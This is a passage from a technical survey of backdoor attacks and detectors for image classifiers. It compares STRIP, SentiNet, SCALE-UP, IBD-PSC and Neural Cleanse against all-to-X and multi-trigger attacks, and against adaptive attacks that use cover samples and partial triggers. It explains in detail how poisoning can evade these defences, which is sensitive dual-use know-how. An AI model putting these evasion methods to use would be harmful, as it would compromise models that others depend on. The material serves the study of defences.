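- A dog's head from an ordinary photograph covers 15%. The model assigns 12 images to "dog", and its confidence with noise is 0.85.
- A close-up of a dog covers 60%. The model assigns 70 images to "dog", but its confidence with noise is only 0.35.

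Only the trigger combines a high count with high confidence. To find the limit of normal behaviour, SentiNet measures both numbers for regions from clean images and fits a curve along the outer edge of the results. It flags an image that lies too far beyond this curve, and sets the permitted distance based on how far clean images fall beyond it. Like STRIP, SentiNet needs no examples of attacks.

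### What SentiNet detected

Chou and colleagues used two backdoored networks from other research teams and one ordinary network trained on ImageNet. The detection rates below count only images on which the attack worked.

| Model | Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Square trigger from the Trojan Attack | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road signs | Yellow flower from BadNets | 85.0% | 13.1% |
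| ImageNet | Adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | Printed patch filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The road-sign network gave the weakest result. Chou and colleagues attribute this to its coarser feature maps, which produce less precise heatmaps, so the pasted regions contain parts of the sign as well as the flower. The attack may also have contributed, because BadNets relabelled only stop signs, while the clean images for the paste test came from every class. The flower may therefore have had less effect on some of them.

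An alarm from SentiNet, like one from Neural Cleanse, doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. The ImageNet network had no backdoor, and the patch exploited a weakness left by training.

Chou and colleagues also tried to defeat SentiNet, their own detector. An attacker who can alter every pixel can make Grad-CAM produce almost any heatmap, but a sticker affects the heatmap only near itself, so it could not shift the highlighted region elsewhere. They then optimised patches to fool the model and shrink their own heatmap at the same time. Patches that did better at one did worse at the other, and the best compromise achieved both only about 10% of the time.

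These experiments used adversarial patches against a model that had already been trained. A backdoor attacker who trains the network has more options. The paper discusses only one in detail, teaching the model to classify the noise pattern as the target class. The user can prevent this by choosing the pattern after receiving the model.

Large patches are harder for SentiNet to detect. As a patch grows, the noise test lowers the model's confidence, and the result starts to resemble that of an ordinary large region. Partly transparent patches covering more than 35% of the image fell within the normal range while still fooling the model 90% of the time. Chou and colleagues also expect triggers made of separate pieces to be hard to detect, although Grad-CAM found both patches in 97.4% of the two-patch images.

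SentiNet is also slow. It took about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly to divide the picture into segments. The paper describes this as acceptable for face recognition but impractical for driving. Some neural networks segment images faster, but an attacker can manipulate their output.

A detector that has located a trigger can also remove it. The 2021 overview describes a successor called Februus, which cuts out the suspect region and uses a generative network to repaint it. The network can restore any harmless parts of the picture in that region, but nothing would lead it to redraw the trigger.

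### Which properties each detector needs

Both detectors combine the trigger with the contents of another image, so they work only if the trigger overrides other features. The trigger must also work on inputs of any class, since the clean images come from all classes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP, SentiNet and Neural Cleanse all appear ineffective against triggers that work only on inputs from certain source classes, unless the user has examples of triggered images.

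STRIP and SentiNet differ most in the size of trigger they can detect. SentiNet requires a small trigger in one piece, with edges clear enough, according to the 2021 overview, for the program to cut it out. STRIP doesn't have to locate the trigger, so the trigger can be any size as long as it still works when blended with another picture.

SentiNet also depends on a single target class, because it counts only images whose prediction changes to the suspect image's class. STRIP's formula does not require a single target, although blending may spread the model's prediction across several targets. Wang and colleagues reported in their 2025 all-to-X paper that attacks with several target classes were robust against state-of-the-art defences.

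A user can run STRIP on a model hosted by someone else if the service returns probabilities. SentiNet uses Grad-CAM, which needs the network's internal gradients, so only someone who has the model itself can run it.

### Amplifying pixels or parameters

Later detectors also look for unusually stable predictions, but they disturb the input or the model differently. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the brightness of every pixel by several factors, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and caps the results at the maximum pixel value. The score is the share of these copies that keep the original label, so four out of five gives 0.8. SCALE-UP flags the image if the score exceeds the user's threshold. It needs only predicted labels, so it can be used on even more hosted models than STRIP.

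SCALE-UP relies on the observation that brightening a trigger's pixels doesn't weaken the trigger and may even strengthen it. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP brightens the whole image. The paper supports this with a theorem about a simplified classifier, but the theorem applies as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks usually poison far less of the data, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

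Guo and colleagues used AUC to compare detectors on single images rather than whole models. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP scored 0.97 for BadNets, slightly below STRIP's 0.99. For the warping attack WaNet, SCALE-UP scored about 0.92 and STRIP 0.48, no better than guessing. One likely reason is that SCALE-UP leaves the trigger in the original image, whereas STRIP mixes a second image into it.

An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train the model to give brightened triggered images their original labels. This reduced SCALE-UP's AUC to 0.467, but it also made the backdoor so fragile that a little random noise on the input often stopped the trigger from working.

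In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) identify a weakness in how SCALE-UP brightens images. Pure black and pure white pixels don't change, so a clean image made mostly of them keeps its predicted label and looks suspicious. In a brighter picture, many pixels reach the maximum and turn white, so a white trigger can vanish into the background. In their BadNets test, SCALE-UP flagged 73% of clean images from the target class and 29% of those from other classes.

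Instead, IBD-PSC amplifies the model's parameters, which have no such maximum. It works on batch normalisation layers, which standardise the signals passing through a network, then multiply them by a learned number γ and add another, β. IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5, starting with the last layer and moving backwards until the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. It then makes five versions of the model, each with one more amplified layer than the one before, and averages the probability they give to the label the unaltered model chose for the suspect image. It treats an average above 0.9 as a sign of a trigger.

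On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues report that IBD-PSC reached AUCs between 0.97 and 1.00 for seven attacks, including 0.98 for WaNet. SCALE-UP reached only 0.67 for WaNet in the same tests, well below the figure in its own paper, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the setup. Hou and colleagues also trained models to classify clean images correctly when layers are amplified, which would remove the difference that IBD-PSC measures. Its AUC still stayed above 0.93 in all but one case, where it fell to 0.82. They attribute the high AUCs to IBD-PSC usually amplifying different layers from those the attacker trained against.

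Neither method requires a small trigger, but the theory behind IBD-PSC applies only to backdoors with a single target class. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that sufficiently strong amplification makes a backdoored model assign any input to the target class. Amplification therefore changes the label of a clean image but not that of a triggered image, which already has the target label. If the backdoor has several target classes, the theorem does not establish which one the amplified model would favour, or why triggered images in the others should keep their labels.

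The theorem also suggests that clean images of the target class should keep their label and cause false alarms. IBD-PSC flagged only 0.2% of these images when the attack was BadNets, but 69% when it was WaNet.

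## What happens when one trigger sends inputs to several classes?

In an all-to-X attack, the map G sends a triggered image of class y to class G(y). The cyclic all-to-all map, which moves each class to the next, is the simplest case. To use fewer targets, the attacker divides the classes into X groups and gives each group its own target.

The attack therefore uses neither a single target class nor a strong, dominant trigger, although the trigger can still be a tiny patch.

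### Why the reconstructed trigger stays large

If a model has classes numbered 0 to 9 and an all-to-one attack targets class 3, a 3×3 trigger patch sends nearly every image to that class. Neural Cleanse can therefore reach class 3 with a mask whose norm is about 9, far below what the other classes need.

Under the cyclic map, the patch sends each class to the next, so only images of class 2 go to class 3. When Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that leads to class 3, the pattern has to move more than 99% of the images from all nine other classes, but the patch would move only a ninth of them. The backdoor doesn't help with the other eight classes, so the search has to find changes that would also fool a clean model. Including the patch may interfere, because it pushes those images towards other targets. The pattern's norm for class 3 therefore ends up close to its ordinary value, as it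 does for every other class, so no class stands out.

A better threshold wouldn't help here, because no small pattern works for a whole class. In the earlier example of six triggers with six targets, the search did find six small patterns, and only the anomaly index failed.

Two targets can be enough to cause the problem. If the patch sends five classes to one target and five to another, it still fails on about half the images when Neural Cleanse searches for either target. Wang and colleagues (not the team that built Neural Cleanse) compared the norms in CIFAR-10 models with 1, 2, 5, 8 and 10 target classes. The target's norm was far below those of the other classes when there was only one target, but with two or more, all the norms were similar and Neural Cleanse declared the models clean.

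Searching each pair of source and target classes separately would get around this, because the patch is still a very small change that turns class 2 into class 3. A ten-class model has 90 such pairs, and ten of them would have small triggers under the cyclic map. But a model with 200 classes has 39,800 pairs to search. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes a detector that infers the suspicious pairs jointly and then assesses the sizes of their reconstructed triggers together. The researchers tested it on attacks that pair any number of source classes with any targets. They report that it beat earlier detectors' accuracy by 17% on CIFAR-10, 4% on GTSRB and 8% on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

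### Six defences tested on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested six published defences on all-to-X attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, used a 3×3 white square as the trigger, and poisoned 5% of the training data. The attacker supplied data but had no control over training. They used the cyclic map for ten targets and assigned targets at random for fewer.

Three of the defences were Neural Cleanse, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) looks for training samples that the network learns unusually quickly and makes the network unlearn them. V&B ("the Victim and the Beneficiary") also assumes that the network learns poisoned samples faster than clean ones. Fine-pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor rather than ordinary recognition.

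The table gives the percentage of triggered images on which the attack still worked after each defence. Each figure is the average of five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Defence | 1 target | 2 targets | 5 targets | 8 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 ± 0.1 | 89.2 ± 1.5 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 87.4 ± 0.6 | 86.7 ± 0.5 |
| ABL | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 86.0 ± 4.1 | 78.4 ± 5.3 | 81.2 ± 3.0 | 79.0 ± 3.7 |
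| V&B | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 4.6 ± 5.7 | 58.9 ± 13.2 | 85.7 ± 6.0 | 85.4 ± 1.5 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 5.9 ± 8.6 | 43.0 ± 35.6 | 51.6 ± 34.0 | 72.5 ± 9.1 |
| SCALE-UP | 12.1 ± 10.2 | 46.6 ± 12.0 | 53.9 ± 12.0 | 68.8 ± 4.2 | 73.3 ± 4.6 |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.0 ± 9.2 | 90.3 ± 0.6 | 86.0 ± 2.2 | 87.8 ± 0.5 | 86.4 ± 1.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 79.3 ± 17.6 | 71.5 ± 18.5 | 47.1 ± 40.4 | 5.8 ± 10.1 |

All six defences worked against the all-to-one attack. With more than one target, attack success stayed above 70% in 14 of the 24 combinations. The figures for Neural Cleanse are almost the same as with no defence, which would be expected if it classified the models as clean and so repaired nothing.

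Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the methods remains effective against all-to-X attacks. That is too strong for attacks with two targets, where V&B and IBD-PSC cut average success to about 5%. Fine-pruning also did well against ten targets, cutting success to 5.8%. They argue that pruning should fail because triggered images pass through the same recognition process as clean ones, leaving no separate backdoor neurons to remove. By that argument, fine-pruning should do worst against ten targets, so its result there needs another explanation.

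The table measures attack success after repair, not detection rate. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC normally check images at run time. To compare them with the other defences, the researchers used each one to pick out 1% of the training samples and then made the model unlearn those samples. The 72.5% for IBD-PSC therefore doesn't mean it would miss 72.5% of triggered images in a deployed system. A detector could flag many triggered images at run time and still pick the wrong training samples for unlearning, or the unlearning could fail.

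Wang and colleagues examined two of the detection signals directly. IBD-PSC relies on predictions for triggered images staying the same when it amplifies the model's parameters, which happened only with one target. With more targets, accuracy on triggered images dropped quickly as the researchers amplified more layers. ABL relies on the training loss on poisoned samples falling early, which also happened only with one target. With ten, the loss was higher on poisoned samples than on clean ones. Learning a separate answer for each class is harder than learning to output "truck" whenever a patch appears, so the network no longer learns the backdoor first.

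Some results also varied widely between runs. With eight targets, attack success after fine-pruning averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 40.4 points. Since attack success without a defence was about 87%, fine-pruning probably removed the backdoor almost completely in some runs and barely weakened it in others. Results for IBD-PSC varied nearly as much with five and eight targets.

### Fewer poisoned images

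The poisoning rate also affects how well the defences work. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6% of the training data poisoned. At 0.2%, or 100 images, ABL cut attack success to between 2.3% and 3.6% for every number of targets from two to ten. At 0.6%, attack success after ABL was between 44.1% and 68.5%. The reason ABL worked so well at the lowest rate isn't clear, though a backdoor learned from 100 images may be easier to erase.

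Neural Cleanse also did better against two targets at these rates than at 5%. At 0.6%, it left average attack success at 30.3%, with a standard deviation of 29.9 points, so it must have worked in some runs. One possible reason is that the classes were divided unevenly between the targets. If one target receives seven of the ten classes, the backdoor helps a search for that target much more than it would with an even split.

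Poisoning so little data also makes the attack less reliable when it has several targets. At a poisoning rate of 0.2% and with no defence, success fell from 87.8% with one target to 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. The all-to-one attack uses all 100 poisoned images to train the network on a single target class, while the ten-target attack has only about ten images for each class.

More poisoning reduces this drop in success but may not eliminate it. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time with ten targets, compared with 97.4% with one. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, it will probably also give a triggered cat the target meant for dogs, and the attack on that image will fail. Clean accuracy therefore sets a rough upper limit on the success of an all-to-all attack, and a clean network of the same kind classified 91.7% of images correctly.

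### Choosing the groups and targets

Earlier all-to-X attacks sent each class to the next one or to a random target. Wang and colleagues suspected that these assignments made the attack harder to learn than necessary, so they grouped similar classes and gave each group a target class that looks as different from it as possible.

Grouping helps because the network has to tell the groups apart. Cats and dogs share many features, so a network can separate them from the other classes with a fairly simple boundary, while a group of dogs and lorries needs a more complicated one.

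The choice of target class matters because the network learns the backdoor alongside its ordinary task. To classify images of cats and dogs with the trigger as "bird", it must sometimes treat animal features as evidence for "bird", while also learning to tell cats, dogs and birds apart. The two tasks interfere less when the target is "truck", which has less in common with cats and dogs.

To measure similarity, Wang and colleagues take the average features of each class from a surrogate model, which stands in for the victim's. They then choose the map that maximises the total distance

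Σᵢ Σⱼ d(j, G(Cᵢ))

where Cᵢ is a group, j runs over the classes in it, and d(j, G(Cᵢ)) is the distance between class j and the group's target. On CIFAR-10 with ten targets, the resulting map sent aeroplanes to dogs, cars to deer, birds to lorries and cats to ships, with each pair also exchanged in the other direction. Since CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and only four vehicle classes, frogs and horses were left to exchange places with each other.

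Wang and colleagues tested the idea about grouping on 200 random maps with two targets. They scored each map by how similar the classes within a group were to one another, compared with those in the nearest other group. This score correlated with attack success at 0.514. In a similar test of target distance, using all-to-all maps, the correlation was 0.416, which they describe as not statistically significant. These correlations would account for about a quarter and a sixth of the variation in success, respectively, so the choice of map is only one of several things that affect the attack.

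The gains were larger on datasets with more classes. Average attack success rose by 5.2 to 9.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, depending on the number of targets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose by 25.8 points with ten targets, 17.5 with 50 and 5.7 with 100. With 100 targets, every class is its own group, so only the choice of target can help. A random map is much less likely to be fairly good for 100 classes than for ten.

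In an experiment with 20 targets on CIFAR-100, choosing the groups at random lowered success by 23.8 points compared with the full method, while choosing the targets at random lowered it by 0.8. With 100 targets, choosing the targets at random lowered success by 7.1 points. Grouping therefore provides most of the benefit when many classes share a target.

The better maps also helped the attack survive defences. In 58 of 72 combinations of defence, poisoning rate and number of targets, more triggered images were still classified as their targets than with the ordinary map. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of a clean model's. Wang and colleagues tested the defences only on CIFAR-10 because running Neural Cleanse on the larger datasets took too much computing power.

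An attacker who uses the best map has less choice over which errors the model makes. For example, the attacker might want the model to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, but the method may assign them a different target. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing the required pairs first and then optimising the rest, but they leave closer study to future work.

In their tests, small patches worked better as triggers than faint patterns blended over the whole image, because the patterns interfered with the features needed to recognise the source class. This limits how far an attacker can use a whole-image trigger to target several classes.

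### Evidence on STRIP and SentiNet

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tested STRIP on an all-to-all attack on MNIST, in which the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one. The attack worked on 95.9% of triggered images. When set to reject 3% of clean images, STRIP missed 99.2% of triggered ones, so it flagged triggered images less often than clean ones.

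The likely reason is that blending hides the source class. If STRIP blends a triggered 3 with an 8, the blended image doesn't clearly determine whether the output should be 4 or 9. The network may divide its prediction between several classes, so the entropy stays high even though the trigger is still visible.

Having several targets may not fully explain the result. Veldanda and Garg also tested STRIP on two attacks with only one target. It missed every image with a Post-it note trigger on GTSRB, and 99.95% of images when the trigger was a photographic filter. The original STRIP tests had much lower miss rates for patches on MNIST and GTSRB, so the training setup or the way Veldanda and Garg applied STRIP may have contributed.

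Neural Cleanse also failed on the all-to-all attack. Fine-pruning lowered attack success from 95.9% to 57.4%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues obtained a much lower 5.8% on CIFAR-10, but the two experiments used different datasets, triggers and networks.

Veldanda and Garg did not test SentiNet either, but its paste test should also fail under the cyclic map. Suppose the suspect image shows class 2 and the model outputs class 3. SentiNet cuts out the patch and pastes it onto 100 clean images, ten from each class. Only the ten images of class 2 become class 3, so the patch scores about 10, close to the 12 that a dog's head from an ordinary photograph scored in the earlier invented example. If SentiNet counted every change of label instead, the patch would score close to 100 and might stand out again, because the cyclic map moves every class.

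Even before the paste test, SentiNet may have trouble isolating the patch. The network's prediction depends on both the patch and the object in the picture, so the Grad-CAM heatmap could include both.

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest experimental evidence. It compared Grad-CAM heatmaps of clean images in a clean model with those of triggered images in a backdoored model, and found that they highlighted similar regions. But the trigger was faint noise spread over the whole image, which would be hard to locate even with one target class. The comparison therefore gives little information about a small patch with several target classes.

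### A separate trigger for each target

An attacker can also target several classes by using several triggers. One sticker might make the model output "truck" and another "ship", whatever the picture shows. Each sticker is an ordinary all-to-one trigger with all the properties that detectors check for.

Wang and colleagues compared their all-to-X attack with One-to-N, an earlier design that changes the intensity of a patch to select the target. After repair with IBD-PSC, One-to-N's success rate was below 40% with 2, 5, 8 and 10 targets. The all-to-X attack's success rate fell below 40% only with two targets. Each One-to-N patch determines the predicted class regardless of the image, so predictions for patched images stay stable when IBD-PSC amplifies the model's parameters.

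Veldanda and Garg's experiments on YouTube Face allow a similar comparison for STRIP. They used lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses as triggers. One model mapped all three triggers to the same person, and another mapped each trigger to a different person. STRIP was again set to reject 3% of clean images. The researchers gave Neural Cleanse the correct target labels, which a real user would not have.

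| Trigger | Missed by STRIP, same target | Missed by STRIP, different targets | Success after Neural Cleanse repair, same target | Success after Neural Cleanse repair, different targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 11.8% | 15.9% | 0% | 30.8% |
| Eyebrows | 63.7% | 53.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 5.8% | 15.6% | 8.7% | 95.7% |

In both models, STRIP caught most of the lipstick and sunglasses triggers but missed more than half of the eyebrow triggers. Its detection rate depended more on the kind of trigger than on the number of targets. Neural Cleanse was less consistent, and left the sunglasses trigger nearly intact when each trigger had its own target.

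*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022) makes separate triggers harder to see. Its N-to-N attack hides one trigger in the red, green or blue channel of an image, and each channel leads to a different class. With 10% of the data poisoned, average success for the three channels was between 93% and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Neural Cleanse gave this CIFAR-10 model a maximum anomaly index of 1.65 and missed the backdoor. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, it flagged classes 0, 2 and 7, while the true targets were 0, 1 and 2. Xue and colleagues still call the attack robust, because the reconstructed triggers looked nothing like the real ones and one target went undetected. Those failures matter to someone who wants to repair the model, but the flags would have correctly warned a user who only had to decide whether to accept it.

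The same paper describes an N-to-One attack, in which all three channels must carry their triggers to make the model output a single target class. Neural Cleanse did not detect it on either dataset, with indices of 0.81 and 1.52. Attack success on CIFAR-10 averaged 90.2% with all three triggers and about 25% with any one of them. A partly reconstructed trigger would therefore look much less effective than the complete one.

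### Many triggers in the same dataset

Different attackers may also poison the same data without knowing about each other. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put ten published triggers, ranging from a single pixel to patterns covering the whole image, into one training set. In one version all ten triggers led to the same class, in another they all used the cyclic all-to-all map, and in a third the targets were random.

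One network could learn all ten triggers. When each trigger had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, average success was 98.5% with one target, 88.0% with the all-to-all map and 86.4% with random targets. When the ten triggers shared 0.2% of the data, or about ten images each, success fell to 33.3%, 3.0% and 23.3%, respectively. The all-to-all rate fell most because the network had to learn ten different target classes for each trigger from those ten images.

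Results for individual networks support the idea that clean accuracy limits an all-to-all attack. The figures below are for the BadNets patch with all ten triggers in the poisoned data.

| Network | Clean accuracy of the all-to-all model | All-to-all success | All-to-one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.7% | 86.0% | 100% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 93.0% | 92.8% | 100% |
| ViT-Small | 98.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
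| ViT-Base | 98.5% | 98.0% | 100% |

With plenty of poisoned data, using ten target classes weakened the attack only slightly on the two vision transformers (ViTs), a newer type of image network. An attacker who can poison only a few images would still have too few examples per class.

The version with random targets seems to belong with the designs that use a separate trigger for each target. Li and colleagues describe the labels as random, but several triggers succeeded on more than 99% of images, which would be impossible if every poisoned image had its own random label. Each trigger presumably had one fixed target. The main exceptions were the BadNets patch and an altered version of it, which succeeded on 52% and 42% of images. The network probably confused these two similar patches when they led to different classes.

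In plots of the network's internal features, triggered images formed distinct clusters for the single target and for random targets, but no meaningful clusters for the all-to-all map. A defence that looks for a compact group of unusual samples would thus find little in the all-to-all case.

Li and colleagues tested four methods for detecting backdoored models, including Neural Cleanse and UMD. All four did well when the ten triggers shared a target, but their AUC fell by nearly 50% for the all-to-all map and 40% for random targets. The methods also failed to identify the target classes. UMD did poorly even though Xiang and colleagues had designed it for attacks with several source and target classes, so its earlier results may not carry over to models with many triggers.

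The failure on random targets shows that separate triggers aren't always easy to detect. If most classes have a small trigger, Neural Cleanse's anomaly index has no majority of normal classes to compare them with.

Repair was also harder. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons that are especially sensitive to small changes, reduced average attack success to 9.7% when all triggers shared a target, but only to 67.5% for the all-to-all map. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues combined unlearning with a second repair method and reduced attack success to 3% or less while keeping clean accuracy above 90%.

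### Choosing the target during the attack

In an all-to-all attack, the map fixes the wrong label for each class, so an attacker who trains the model to classify triggered cats as ships cannot later choose to have them classified as lorries. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack without this restriction. A generative network takes an image and a chosen target class and produces a faint trigger for that combination. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, so that the classifier learns to respond to the generator's triggers.

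Marksman requires control over the whole training process. When Huang and colleagues tested it with triggers added only to the training data, it succeeded on 0.9% of CIFAR-10 images at a 1% poisoning rate and 37.5% at 10%. They designed their own attack for someone who only supplies data. It computes noise that pushes an image towards the chosen class in a clean surrogate model, then uses the noisy images as poisoned samples. At a 1% poisoning rate, it succeeded on 98.5% of images in CIFAR-10, 85.5% in GTSRB and 22.2% in Tiny ImageNet.

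For comparison, they trained models with a separate visible patch for every target. With 1% of the data poisoned, the patches worked on 94.7% of CIFAR-10 images but only 0.2% of Tiny ImageNet images. That rate gives about 50 poisoned images per target on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The network has less to learn when the trigger is noise that already resembles the target class.

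In Huang and colleagues' tests, STRIP could not separate clean images from triggered ones because the two groups had similar entropy distributions on all four datasets. But part of the attack's success comes from ordinary adversarial noise. When the researchers applied noise from four surrogate models to images given to a clean classifier, the classifier predicted the chosen class in 41% to 76% of cases, compared with 82% to 97% for a backdoored one. The attacker also has to compute new noise for every image and target, whereas an all-to-X attack can use the same printed sticker each time.

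## What do auxiliary datasets contribute to these attacks?

Backdoor attackers use auxiliary data for several purposes, and defenders need it too. An attacker who supplies training data can include cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, to weaken the trigger's effect. An attacker who can't see the victim's training set can train a surrogate model on other data and use it to design a trigger. An attacker who alters a finished model may need auxiliary data to keep it accurate on ordinary inputs.

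### How cover samples weaken a trigger

Suppose an attacker puts a yellow square on 20 training pictures, ten of cats and ten of dogs. In an ordinary attack, the attacker labels all 20 "truck". The network can match these labels by learning that a yellow square means "truck", regardless of the animal.

Now suppose the attacker relabels only five of the cats and five of the dogs, chosen at random, and leaves the correct labels on the other ten pictures. The simple rule is wrong half the time. To match every label, the network has to use details of the individual pictures as well as the square. On a new picture, the square makes "truck" more likely but doesn't decide the prediction by itself.

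This could also affect STRIP, which flags an image if the network's predictions on its blends have low entropy. If blending hid the animal completely, a network that relied on the square alone would give "truck" a probability of 50% and "cat" and "dog" 25% each. The entropy would be 1.5 bits, compared with zero after the ordinary attack. A real network may not learn exactly these probabilities, but its training would encourage less certain predictions.

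The attacker can also choose the cover samples systematically. If the attacker labels all cat images with the square as trucks but keeps the correct labels on all dog images with the square, the network can learn to respond to the square only on cats. TaCT and the horizontal class backdoor use cover samples in this way to limit a trigger to some inputs. *BELT* (2023) and GRASP put altered triggers on cover samples to make the model respond only to the exact trigger.

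### Qi's test of latent separability

Several defences look for poisoned training samples by examining the network's latent representation, the list of numbers it computes for each image just before the final classification. In a typical backdoored network, the images labelled "truck" form two clusters, one of real trucks and one of triggered images. The defender removes the suspicious cluster and trains a new network on the rest.

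*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons for this separation. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it outweighs everything else in the image. It may also learn the backdoor as a separate shortcut that has little to do with its ordinary task. Cover samples work against both, because the network can't classify them correctly from the trigger alone.

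They also make the attack less reliable. To compensate, Qi and colleagues put weakened or partial triggers on the training images and used a stronger trigger during the attack. They also varied the partial triggers so that the poisoned samples would not form one compact cluster. They used this approach with two kinds of trigger, a picture blended over the whole image (Adap-Blend) and a set of small patches (Adap-Patch). In both cases, the attacker supplied data but did not control training.

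The table shows results on CIFAR-10 against SPECTRE, the strongest of the four defences tested. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the training set.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Mislabelled images that SPECTRE removed | Success after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blended picture | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% |
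| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% |

Both adaptive attacks also survived the other three defences (Spectral Signature, Activation Clustering and SCAn). Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within half a percentage point of a clean model's.

Adap-Patch uses different patches from BadNets, so the table alone doesn't show that the cover samples caused the difference in results. Qi and colleagues therefore tested the Adap-Patch triggers without cover samples. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the mislabelled images in that test, but none when cover samples were used.

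Qi and colleagues don't count cover samples as malicious in their poisoning rates, because cover samples can't plant a backdoor by themselves. If they are counted, Adap-Blend altered 300 images and Adap-Patch altered 450. But the extra images don't explain the evasion. The researchers gave most of the ordinary attacks 300 mislabelled images, and SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of them.

### More cover samples, fewer successful attacks

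Qi and colleagues varied the number of cover samples in Adap-Blend while keeping the 150 mislabelled images.

| Cover samples | Success without a defence | Mislabelled images that SPECTRE removed | Success after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
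| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

SPECTRE already detected nothing with 200 cover samples, so adding more only made the attack less reliable. The small increases in success after retraining probably come from variation between training runs.

Cover samples were not enough by themselves. When the researchers used the full trigger both in training and during the attack, the success rate fell to 52.1% and SPECTRE still removed 28% of the mislabelled images. When they used partial triggers without cover samples, SPECTRE removed 67.3%. The attack also became easier to detect when they increased the number of mislabelled images to around 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the cover samples.

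Evasion was less consistent in other settings. On the VGG-16 network, Spectral Signature removed more than half of the mislabelled images from both attacks. On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, it removed 74.4% of Adap-Patch's mislabelled images, but also a quarter of the clean images. SPECTRE found none of the adaptive attacks' images on GTSRB, but it also missed three of the four ordinary attacks, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of cover samples.

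### What cover samples do to Neural Cleanse and STRIP

The defences in these tests need the training data. Qi and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which don't, on CIFAR-10.

Neural Cleanse reduced Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2%, almost the same as for the ordinary BadNets patch, so the cover samples had apparently not removed the small pattern that Neural Cleanse searches for. Adap-Blend still succeeded on 72.4% of images after Neural Cleanse, but the ordinary blended picture succeeded on 87.5%. Neural Cleanse's failure against Adap-Blend is therefore more likely due to the size of the trigger than to the cover samples.

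STRIP caught 99.9% of images with the Adap-Patch trigger when used as a run-time filter set to reject 10% of clean images, but only 21.3% of the mislabelled images when the researchers used it to filter the training data. This difference is probably because the attacker uses weaker triggers on the training images than at run time. For the BadNets patch, STRIP caught 100% in both tests.

An attacker can also use a weaker trigger at run time, but then the attack fails more often. With one pair of patches, Adap-Patch succeeded on 97.5% of images and STRIP caught 99%. With a less conspicuous pair, the attack succeeded on 86.5% and STRIP caught 70%. With a single patch, the attack succeeded on 25.6% and STRIP caught 5.3%.

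*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) accepts this loss of reliability. It uses what the paper calls reverse training to weaken the association between the trigger and the target class. The reconstructed trigger for the target class is then about as large as those for the other classes, so Neural Cleanse can't distinguish the model from a clean one. This suggests that weakening this association enough can defeat Neural Cleanse, even though the cover samples in Adap-Patch did not defeat it.

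An attacker can also combine cover samples with several target classes. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls cover samples "laundry" and partial triggers "slow release", and combines both with a mapping from source class to target class. These attacks evaded earlier detectors, but the paper reports more than 90% precision for its own detector against every adaptive attack tested. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) also reports good results against Adap-Blend. The 2022 results therefore show a weakness in one family of defences, and later detectors have found other signs of the same attacks.

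### Designing a trigger without the victim's data

Wang and colleagues used a surrogate model to choose the class maps in their all-to-X attack. The clean-label attack *Narcissus* designs its trigger using a surrogate trained mostly on data from outside the victim's task.

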